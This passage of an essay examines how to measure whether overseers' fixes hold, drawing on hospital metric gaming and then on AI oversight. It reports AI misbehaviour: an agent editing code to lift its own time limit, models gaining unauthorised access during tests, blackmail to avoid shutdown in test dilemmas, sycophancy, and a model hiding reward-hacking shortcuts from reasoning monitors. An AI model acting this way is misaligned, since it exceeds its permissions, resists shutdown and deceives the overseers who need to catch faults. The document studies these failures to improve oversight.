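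A measure can also become misleading without deliberate gaming. Since 2012, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has fined hospitals when too many patients are readmitted within 30 days, and a readmission is rather like a recurrence. But hospitals can keep a patient "under observation" instead of admitting them, often on the same ward with the same staff, and Medicare counts such a stay as neither a first admission nor a readmission.

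*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) examined 8.9 million hospital stays from before and after the penalties. For the three conditions that Medicare first targeted, the readmission rate fell by 1.48 percentage points under the official definition, but by only 0.66 points when observation stays were included. The targeted conditions also improved more than others under the official definition, which suggested that the penalties had worked, but this difference disappeared when observation stays were included. Hospitals exempt from the penalties improved more than those subject to them under both definitions.

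Researchers disagree about how much observation stays contributed to the fall in readmissions, and about whether hospitals used them to avoid penalties. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* cites earlier work arguing that these stays had grown too little to explain the fall. Sabbatini and colleagues reply that earlier studies mostly looked at patients who returned for observation and left out those whose first stay was for observation.

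*Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023) found no sign that hospitals deliberately substituted observation stays for readmissions. The editorial *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* reports that observation stays grew from 2.2% to 4.0% of hospital stays for the targeted conditions, and from 4.2% to 5.8% for other conditions. Other Medicare rules were discouraging short admissions at the time, so hospitals had a reason to use observation more for every condition. An assessor looking only for cheating would have found little, but the official figures would still have exaggerated the improvement.

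Changes in how hospitals coded diagnoses also distorted the readmission rate. If hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient, the patients look sicker, and the risk-adjusted rate falls even if just as many return. According to Sabbatini and colleagues, several studies attribute half to two-thirds of the fall after the programme's announcement to changes in coding.

The penalties also raised a worry that hospitals could improve their figures by turning away patients who needed to come back, since a patient who dies at home never counts as a readmission. An assessor therefore has to check deaths after discharge before treating fewer readmissions as good news. A durability measure needs a similar check for worse outcomes if an overseer can prevent a recurrence from being recorded by letting one of them happen first.

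### Avoiding difficult cases

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in 1990, and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in late 1992. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared older patients in these states with those in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994. They used patients' hospital care in the previous year to measure how ill the patients were.

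After publication, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7 to 5.3% less ill than expected from the trend elsewhere. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals have little choice about admitting because they are emergencies, showed no such change. This suggests that surgeons were choosing healthier patients, not that the whole population had become healthier.

The consequences were worst for heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year. Their readmission rate for heart failure rose by a little over two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. It is less clear whether more of them died, because the result depended on when Dranove and colleagues assumed the report cards had begun to affect New York's doctors. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but benefited only slightly.

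Dranove and colleagues also argue that weaker surgeons may have the most to gain from avoiding very ill patients, because differences in skill matter most in those cases. If the engineers who handle difficult changes worst also avoid them, a durability measure will be least able to identify those engineers, even though they are the ones it is most important to find.

However, some of the sorting was useful. Severely ill patients became more concentrated in teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. An assessor therefore has to find out who took the difficult cases and whether some went untreated.

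Other studies of New York found that the quality of surgery improved greatly after publication, but they included only patients who had surgery. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate after surgery can fall while more patients die overall.

In *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection*, Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by following all 111,431 patients diagnosed with bowel cancer in England over four years, whether or not they had surgery. Halfway through, the health service began publishing individual surgeons' death rates for planned operations.

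| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Major operations recorded as urgent or emergency, and so not published | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Predicted deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |

Surgeons apparently neither refused more patients nor reclassified planned operations as urgent. Deaths after planned surgery also fell faster than the earlier trend. However, the share of planned-surgery patients whose cancer had spread fell from 9.6% to 7.2%. This could reflect patient selection, but the method of recording spread changed in the same period and the data became less complete.

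The American and English results may both be right. The English surgeons had less opportunity to manipulate the data, and perhaps less reason to, since published death rates for operations like these rarely identify a surgeon as a poor performer. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), a review, associates publishing heart surgeons' results with modest improvements in some outcomes, but still calls avoidance of risky patients the most consistently documented side effect. In one survey it cites, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a high-risk bypass, which counted in the published figures, than an equally risky operation that didn't.

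### Meeting a target by withdrawing something useful

The worst harm that Bevan and Hood describe happened at a major English hospital. The hospital met its target for seeing new eye patients within a set time by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Waiting times for new patients had really improved, so an auditor checking those records would have found nothing wrong.

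In a milder case, family doctors had to offer appointments within 48 hours, and many practices reportedly responded by refusing to book further ahead. Both cases resemble a fix that lasts because it removes a function, so the assessor has to ask the people who use the service what they have lost.

### What can reduce gaming?

If overseers record their own failures, they can hide or relabel them. A direct remedy is to have someone else detect the failures and match them with earlier fixes. At the online shop, a program could compare payments with orders every night and find double charges without anyone reporting them. The person who decides whether a charge is a recurrence of an earlier problem should not have a bonus that depends on the answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports dividing the work this way. They suggest putting easily measured work into one job with strong incentives,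 and hard-to-measure work into another with weaker ones.

In the English bowel cancer study, data on deaths came from national records, and audit staff entered the clinical data. The lack of apparent gaming is encouraging, but it doesn't directly test whether independent detection prevents gaming, because there was no similar programme to compare it with in which surgeons entered their own data.

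Relabelling a recurrence as a new failure reduces the number of recurrences but leaves the total number of failures unchanged, so an assessor should count both recurrences and total failures. If recurrences fall by ten and new failures in the same service rise by ten, someone should read the reports to check for relabelling. The work on observation stays shows that a fuller count can expose an exaggerated improvement, though it didn't test whether using that count from the start would have changed hospitals' behaviour. But the total includes many failures no overseer could have prevented, so it is a poor basis for ranking individuals.

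Neither remedy deals with excessive caution. To do that, an assessor needs to report what is lost through refusals as well as how well approvals hold, much as English breast screening records both the cancers readers find and the women they recall. The shop could record the share of changes each engineer refuses and how long the other changes wait, and test a sample of the refused changes. It would also need to put some value on the changes it lost, or engineers would still have a reason to refuse them.

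New York tried a different way to reduce caution. In 2006, it excluded heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, from the published results for angioplasty, which opens blocked arteries. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that these patients then became 28% more likely to have the procedure (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%). Mathias (2016) adds that their death rate fell by 24%. Some of this could reflect a general trend towards treating such patients. Zimmet, in *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*, notes that treatment rates in New York stayed below those in states without public reporting, and suggests that some reluctance remained.

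Excluding the hardest cases is one of the few countermeasures with evidence from a real policy change. But the public figures then leave out some of the decisions where skill matters most. An engineer could exploit a similar rule by labelling an ordinary change as exceptionally difficult, so someone else should decide which changes qualify.

Random audits can make concealment riskier. Suppose an engineer has mislabelled four of 50 incidents as new. An auditor who checks ten of the 50 at random has a 60% chance of finding at least one of the four. The engineer can't avoid this by cleaning up particular records unless they know which ones the auditor will choose. In 2002, spot checks at 41 English hospital trusts found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three, so audits can detect gaming. Bevan and Hood expect that unpredictable monitoring would also deter it,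 but they don't test this proposal.

Another option is to use the results only for learning, with no effect on pay or public reputation. This removes much of the reason to game them, and the several-tasks model supports it when important work can't be measured. But it may also remove some of the reason to improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from two studies that report cards affect both patient selection and quality only when they are public. However, the Michigan intensive care units kept infections low for years while reporting their figures to hospital leaders, so private feedback can accompany lasting improvement, at least when managers pay attention to it.

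OSHA recommends rewarding useful behaviour instead of low injury counts. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) gives examples such as rewards for identifying hazards or helping to investigate accidents. An engineer could likewise earn credit for reporting that their own fix has failed. Engineers would then lose less by being honest, although a reward for each report might also produce many trivial ones.

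### Does blame drive reports underground?

Some people would object to any durability measure that names individuals, on the grounds that people who expect blame will hide their failures and the organisation will lose information it needs much more than it needs a ranking of its staff. Bevan and Hood describe how this concealment could spread. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme and chose to suspend the work. If organisations like this suffer for their honesty while others prosper by adjusting their figures, more of them will learn to do the same.

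This objection is strong against measures that rely on people reporting their own failures, but weaker where failures come to light anyway. A surgeon can't hide a death from the national register, and an engineer can't stop customers from noticing that they have paid twice. An organisation can also help engineers who report a failed fix and punish only those who hide one. The English surgeons' results carried their names, and Vallance and colleagues still found no sign that the surgeons had manipulated the data.

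The objection remains convincing for near misses, such as a fault the engineer almost approved but caught by luck. Often only the engineer knows about these, so no independent system can replace a voluntary report. These reports are best left out of the durability measure entirely, because an engineer who reports ten near misses may simply be more honest than a colleague who reports none.

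## How far does this work for people who oversee AI systems?

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules for people who oversee AI. They cover "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The EU had planned to apply these rules from 2 August 2026, but postponed them through an amending law, which took effect on 27 July according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. Some systems already on the market get a grace period.

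The engineer at the online shop would probably fall outside these rules, because writing shop software isn't one of the listed uses. But the rules show that lawmakers currently expect mostly competence from overseers, rather than results.

### What the AI Act asks for

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, override its outputs and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the job.

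In Donabedian's terms, nearly all of this is structure. One rule concerns process and applies when a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the organisation acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Results appear only as a goal, since oversight must "aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the article gives no measure of whether it succeeds.

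Article 26 comes closer to judging overseers by results when it requires organisations to monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. An assessor could use these logs to trace a failure to the person who let it through. Six months may be too short, though. If a rejected job applicant proves discrimination a year later, the record of who accepted the system's recommendation may be gone.

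Inspectors will also have to decide how to test compliance. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two approaches. One is a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. The other is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs and correctly override them.

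A checklist is easy to complete, but an organisation could tick every box and still have overseers who miss most errors. An empirical test measures what overseers do, but specialists have to design it, and its results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for example after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when the checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation can justify it afterwards.

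Following up real decisions would be a useful third approach because it needs no staged experiment and covers the overseer's ordinary work. But it is slow, and some failures never become visible. Langer and colleagues give fairness as an example of a requirement with no agreed right answer, so even with a complete record, an assessor might not know whether a decision had held.

### How often people approve what agents ask

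AI agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests.

That figure alone doesn't show whether users were paying attention, just as following Viogén's recommendations 95% of the time doesn't show whether Spanish police officers were. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 would do harm. A careful engineer might refuse 70, including 18 of the harmful ones, and approve the other 93%. An engineer who refused 70 at random would have the same approval rate but would stop only one or two of the 20 on average.

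Many users eventually stop answering individual requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the coding agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That may be sensible, but it leaves an assessor with fewer recorded approvals to follow up.

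Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, doubt that approval requests and pause buttons achieve much on their own. A pause button is useful only to someone who can tell what the agent has done and when to stop it. They also argue that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people get complacent when it is nearly always right. If so, an overseer's record with an unreliable agent could be a bad guide to how closely they will watch a reliable one.

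### What is different about AI systems

An engineer might tell an AI agent to clean up the payment code, and the agent might then take 200 separate actions under that one approval. Passi and Singh describe this as delegating discretion as well as action, because the agent decides how to reach the goal. They cite an AI system for scientific research that ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Approval of the experiment would not have included permission to change the limit.

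This makes the escaped-failure rate depend heavily on what counts as one approval. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, and the actions are independent, an approval that covers 200 of them has an 18% chance of leading to at least one failure. An engineer who approves each action separately would have a failure rate of 0.1% per approval for the same work. An assessor should therefore record how many actions each approval covered, and compare failures per action as well as per approval. The engineer also decides how broad the permission is. If the agent needed access only to the payment code but the engineer gave it the whole database, any damage to the database should count against the engineer.

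Developers also replace AI models often, sometimes every few months, which cuts the follow-up window short. Suppose the shop changes the model behind its agent every 120 days, and the engineer makes fixes at a steady rate. Only a quarter of the fixes will then get a full 90 days with the model they were made for. After the change, a failure may return or stay away because of the new model rather than the fix.

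It would be best to record separately whether a fix held while the model stayed the same and whether it survived the next replacement. A fix outside the model has a better chance of surviving. If the payment system refuses a second charge for the same order, it will do so whichever model writes the code. If the engineer has only added "never charge twice" to the agent's instructions, the next model may interpret that instruction differently. This is much like the difference between redesigning equipment and reminding staff, except that the model is completely replaced several times a year.

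Comparisons between overseers also have to account for which model each one reviewed. An engineer who reviewed a weak model's work last spring faced different faults from a colleague reviewing a strong model's work now.

The most serious failures are rare and can be hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

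Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of such tests. This search missed a set of transcripts, and the company did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

Whoever accepted the test setup would have had a clean record for about seven months after the January incident, because nobody had looked in the right place. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are closer to one failed approval than to four. The later search is fairly reassuring because it was broad and found the four known cases again, but it could have missed incidents of a kind that neither the first filter nor Claude recognised.

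Safeguards can also have long gaps. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. A follow-up window is informative only if the means of detecting failures worked throughout it.

### Did announced fixes to chatbots hold?

Some fixes to chatbots are publicly known, because many people notice when a popular chatbot misbehaves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, a tendency called sycophancy. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

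OpenAI's approval of the model had failed almost at once. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its automated tests and a user trial had looked good, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it went ahead with the launch. The testers could not point to a failed test, but their judgment was better than the company's decision to launch. If OpenAI had kept a record of such warnings and what followed, it could have learned whose doubts to take seriously.

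Whether withdrawing the update held as a fix depends on what counts as recurrence. If only the return of the faulty update counts, the fix held, because that update didn't come back. But the problem was never limited to that update. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on the company's own sycophancy test and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. If any sycophancy counts, withdrawing the update reduced the problem without removing it, and replacing the model reduced it further. Some users missed the old model, though, and OpenAI gave paying customers access to it again within days.

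Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a harder case. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt, the text it receives before a conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

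This time, beyond reversing the change, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI said an update had introduced outdated instructions, which were active for 16 hours.

If failure means an unauthorised change to the prompt, the February fix failed within three months. The May fix held at least until July, since xAI didn't describe the July update as unauthorised. If failure means Grok spreading extremist claims because of its instructions, the May fix lasted eight weeks. The broader definition seems to me a fairer test of the company, because the public cared about what Grok posted, not who had edited the prompt.

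The monitoring team is easier to judge because it was meant to catch bad replies quickly and had 16 hours in July to do so.

Deliberate tests can expose a weak fix before another scandal does. In January 2026, after Grok had produced many sexualised pictures of real people, xAI's social network X announced measures to prevent this. Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and still got sexualised images for most of their prompts.

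These cases became famous because something went badly wrong, so they don't show how often fixes to chatbots fail. They also provide little information about individuals, because the companies rarely identify who approved a change. But they show that a developer's announcement of a fix is no better evidence than a closed action item.

### Fixes that only seem to hold

A fix to an AI model can remove the sign of a problem without removing the problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in tests of Claude's behaviour in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

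The obvious fix was to train the model on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more training data to about 1%. This was an excellent result on the original test, but misbehaviour did not fall on separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situations.

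Training worked better when the researchers used different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These examples produced the same improvement on the original test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on an audit. They looked much less like the test, so the improvement was more likely to reflect a general change in behaviour.

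A released model showed the same weakness. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, where its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models. An assessor who counted only further blackmail in the test as recurrence would have judged the fix a success. Kutasov and colleagues call such fixes risky because they make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

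The remedy is to hide some tests from the people making the fix and judge the fix by those tests. Even passing them may not show that the fix works, because a developer's other training could resemble the hidden tests by accident. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company's training has merely taught its models to do well on the published tests.

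A fix can also mislead overseers by removing the signs of cheating they look for. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of cheating, such as writing a program that passes its tests without doing the job. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%.

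With the penalty, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Yet anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

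Open discussion didn't fall this way in a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and didn't produce a released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, an assessor should count the shortcuts themselves wherever possible. At the online shop, that would mean comparing payments with orders instead of counting how often the agent's notes mention a double charge.

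### Who gets the credit when nothing goes wrong?

An AI model that can't do serious damage can have a clean record even if it is poorly supervised. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered this possibility in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training.

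METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied on the company's internal report, so it is an informed judgment rather than a measurement. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says the company removed nothing and the review's conclusions didn't change.

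Suppose one overseer would stop 90% of a model's dangerous actions and another would stop 10%. If the model never attempts anything that could succeed, both will have perfect records, and even after years nobody could tell from those records which overseer is better. If a more capable successor then makes 50 serious attempts, the first overseer will let through about five and the second about 45.

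Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into separate claims about what the models can do, how they tend to behave and whether safeguards would limit the harm. A year without a catastrophe doesn't show which of these claims were true. Part of the argument is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden problems unlikely in the current ones. This relies on a record that has held, and the report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

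A judgment can also be wrong without causing harm. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and had judged that its models were below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, a safety official who approved the original judgment would have made a mistake that counting accidents would not reveal.

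So an assessor should credit overseers for a quiet period only if there is evidence that they had something to stop. Records of real attempts they caught would be one kind of evidence. If there are too few real attempts, the assessor can stage some.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a fault that someone deliberately puts into the work to see whether the overseer catches it. Airports have developed this idea furthest. In a method called threat image projection, software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which bags contain a projected image. If they raise the alarm, they see a message that the threat was fictional. They also see a message if they miss it. The airport gets a record of how many projected threats each screener catches during ordinary work.

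The online shop could do something similar by planting a fault in a small share of the agent's changes, such as a payment retry that never checks whether the first attempt went through. A program would have to remove each planted fault before the change reached customers, even if the engineer had approved it.

Planting faults measures an engineer's detection rate much sooner than waiting for real failures does. If an engineer catches 40 of 50 planted faults, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If only 2% of real changes contained a fault that a review could catch, the engineer would have to review about 2,500 changes to see 50 faulty ones, and some of the faults the engineer missed might never be discovered. An assessor would need to give each engineer only about 32 planted faults to have an 80% chance of telling one who catches 90% of faults from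 one who catches 60%.

How often the shop plants faults matters, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An engineer who meets a planted fault in every other change will therefore probably catch a larger share of faults than one who almost never meets a fault. This may be an advantage if the shop plants faults permanently, since the tests could also keep reviewers alert to real faults.

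Planted errors test only whether overseers catch the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. In one, an officer searching an investigator by hand missed a fake explosive taped to his back. Projecting images into scans of bags can't test hand searches. The most important faults in AI agents may be ones nobody has imagined yet, so a high score on planted errors would be better evidence that an overseer catches familiar mistakes than that they catch new ones.

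Overseers might also learn to recognise the planted faults by their style, or resent the tests. The shop could reduce both problems by basing the faults on real past failures and telling engineers in advance that some faults will be planted. It would also have to count rejections, since an engineer can catch every planted fault by rejecting everything. Breast screening readers' PERFORMS scores are linked to their real results, but a similar link for planted faults in code review would need to be checked.

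### Blind second review

A second person could also review a sample of the same work without knowing what the first decided. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches already requires two people to check a match separately, though it doesn't require anyone to use the results to evaluate the checkers.

Two independent reviews can be used to estimate how many faults both reviewers missed. Suppose one engineer finds 20 faults in a batch of changes, another finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The first engineer found 12 of the second's 15, which suggests that the first catches 80% of faults. If that rate applies to the whole batch, the batch contained about 20 / 0.8 = 25 faults. Together the engineers found 23, so about two remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations.

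The estimate depends on the engineers missing different faults. If both trust the agent's summary, they will tend to miss the same ones, and the true number of faults will be higher than the estimate. Passi and Singh observed a laboratory where an agent appeared to complete a scientific task, but a closer look showed that it had taken a shortcut or used mismatched data. A second reviewer who sees only the finished result could easily make the same mistake as the first, so at least one reviewer should look at the record of what the agent did.

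Second review also covers the changes an overseer blocks, which planted errors and failure counts mostly leave out. If a colleague would have approved ten of the changes the engineer refused, that doesn't show who is right, but someone can then examine those ten and perhaps try them on a copy of the site.

### Asking overseers to predict which fixes will last

When overseers accept a fix, an assessor could also ask them how likely it is to hold and what would make it fail. The engineer might give the payment check a 90% chance of lasting 90 days and say a change to the order number format could break it. This takes a minute, and the shop knows right away which fixes to watch.

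The assessor can grade the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the fix held and 0 if it failed. A 90% prediction scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the fix holds and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and people get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Suppose ten of 100 fixes fail. An engineer who gives every fix a 90% chance of working gets a score of 0.09. A second engineer gives 80 fixes a 95% chance, and four of them fail. They give the other 20 a 70% chance, and six of them fail. Their score is 0.08, only slightly better, but their predictions are much more useful because they identify a group of fixes that fail six times as often as the rest.

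Long-term predictions can't be scored until their outcomes are known. But several engineers can predict whether the same fix will hold, so each result gives information about all of them. Some predictions about AI models can also be checked quickly. For example, before running a separate audit, a developer could ask the people who approved a training fix whether the improvement will carry over. If they expected misbehaviour to fall and it doesn't, the developer learns within days that they misunderstood the fix.

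Predictions measure how well overseers understand their decisions, but overseers can understand a decision well and still make a bad one. An engineer could approve a string of poor fixes, correctly predict that most will fail, and get an excellent score. The method is also untested as a way to judge people who oversee AI, so an employer would do better to use it at first only as a source of warnings, with no effect on pay.
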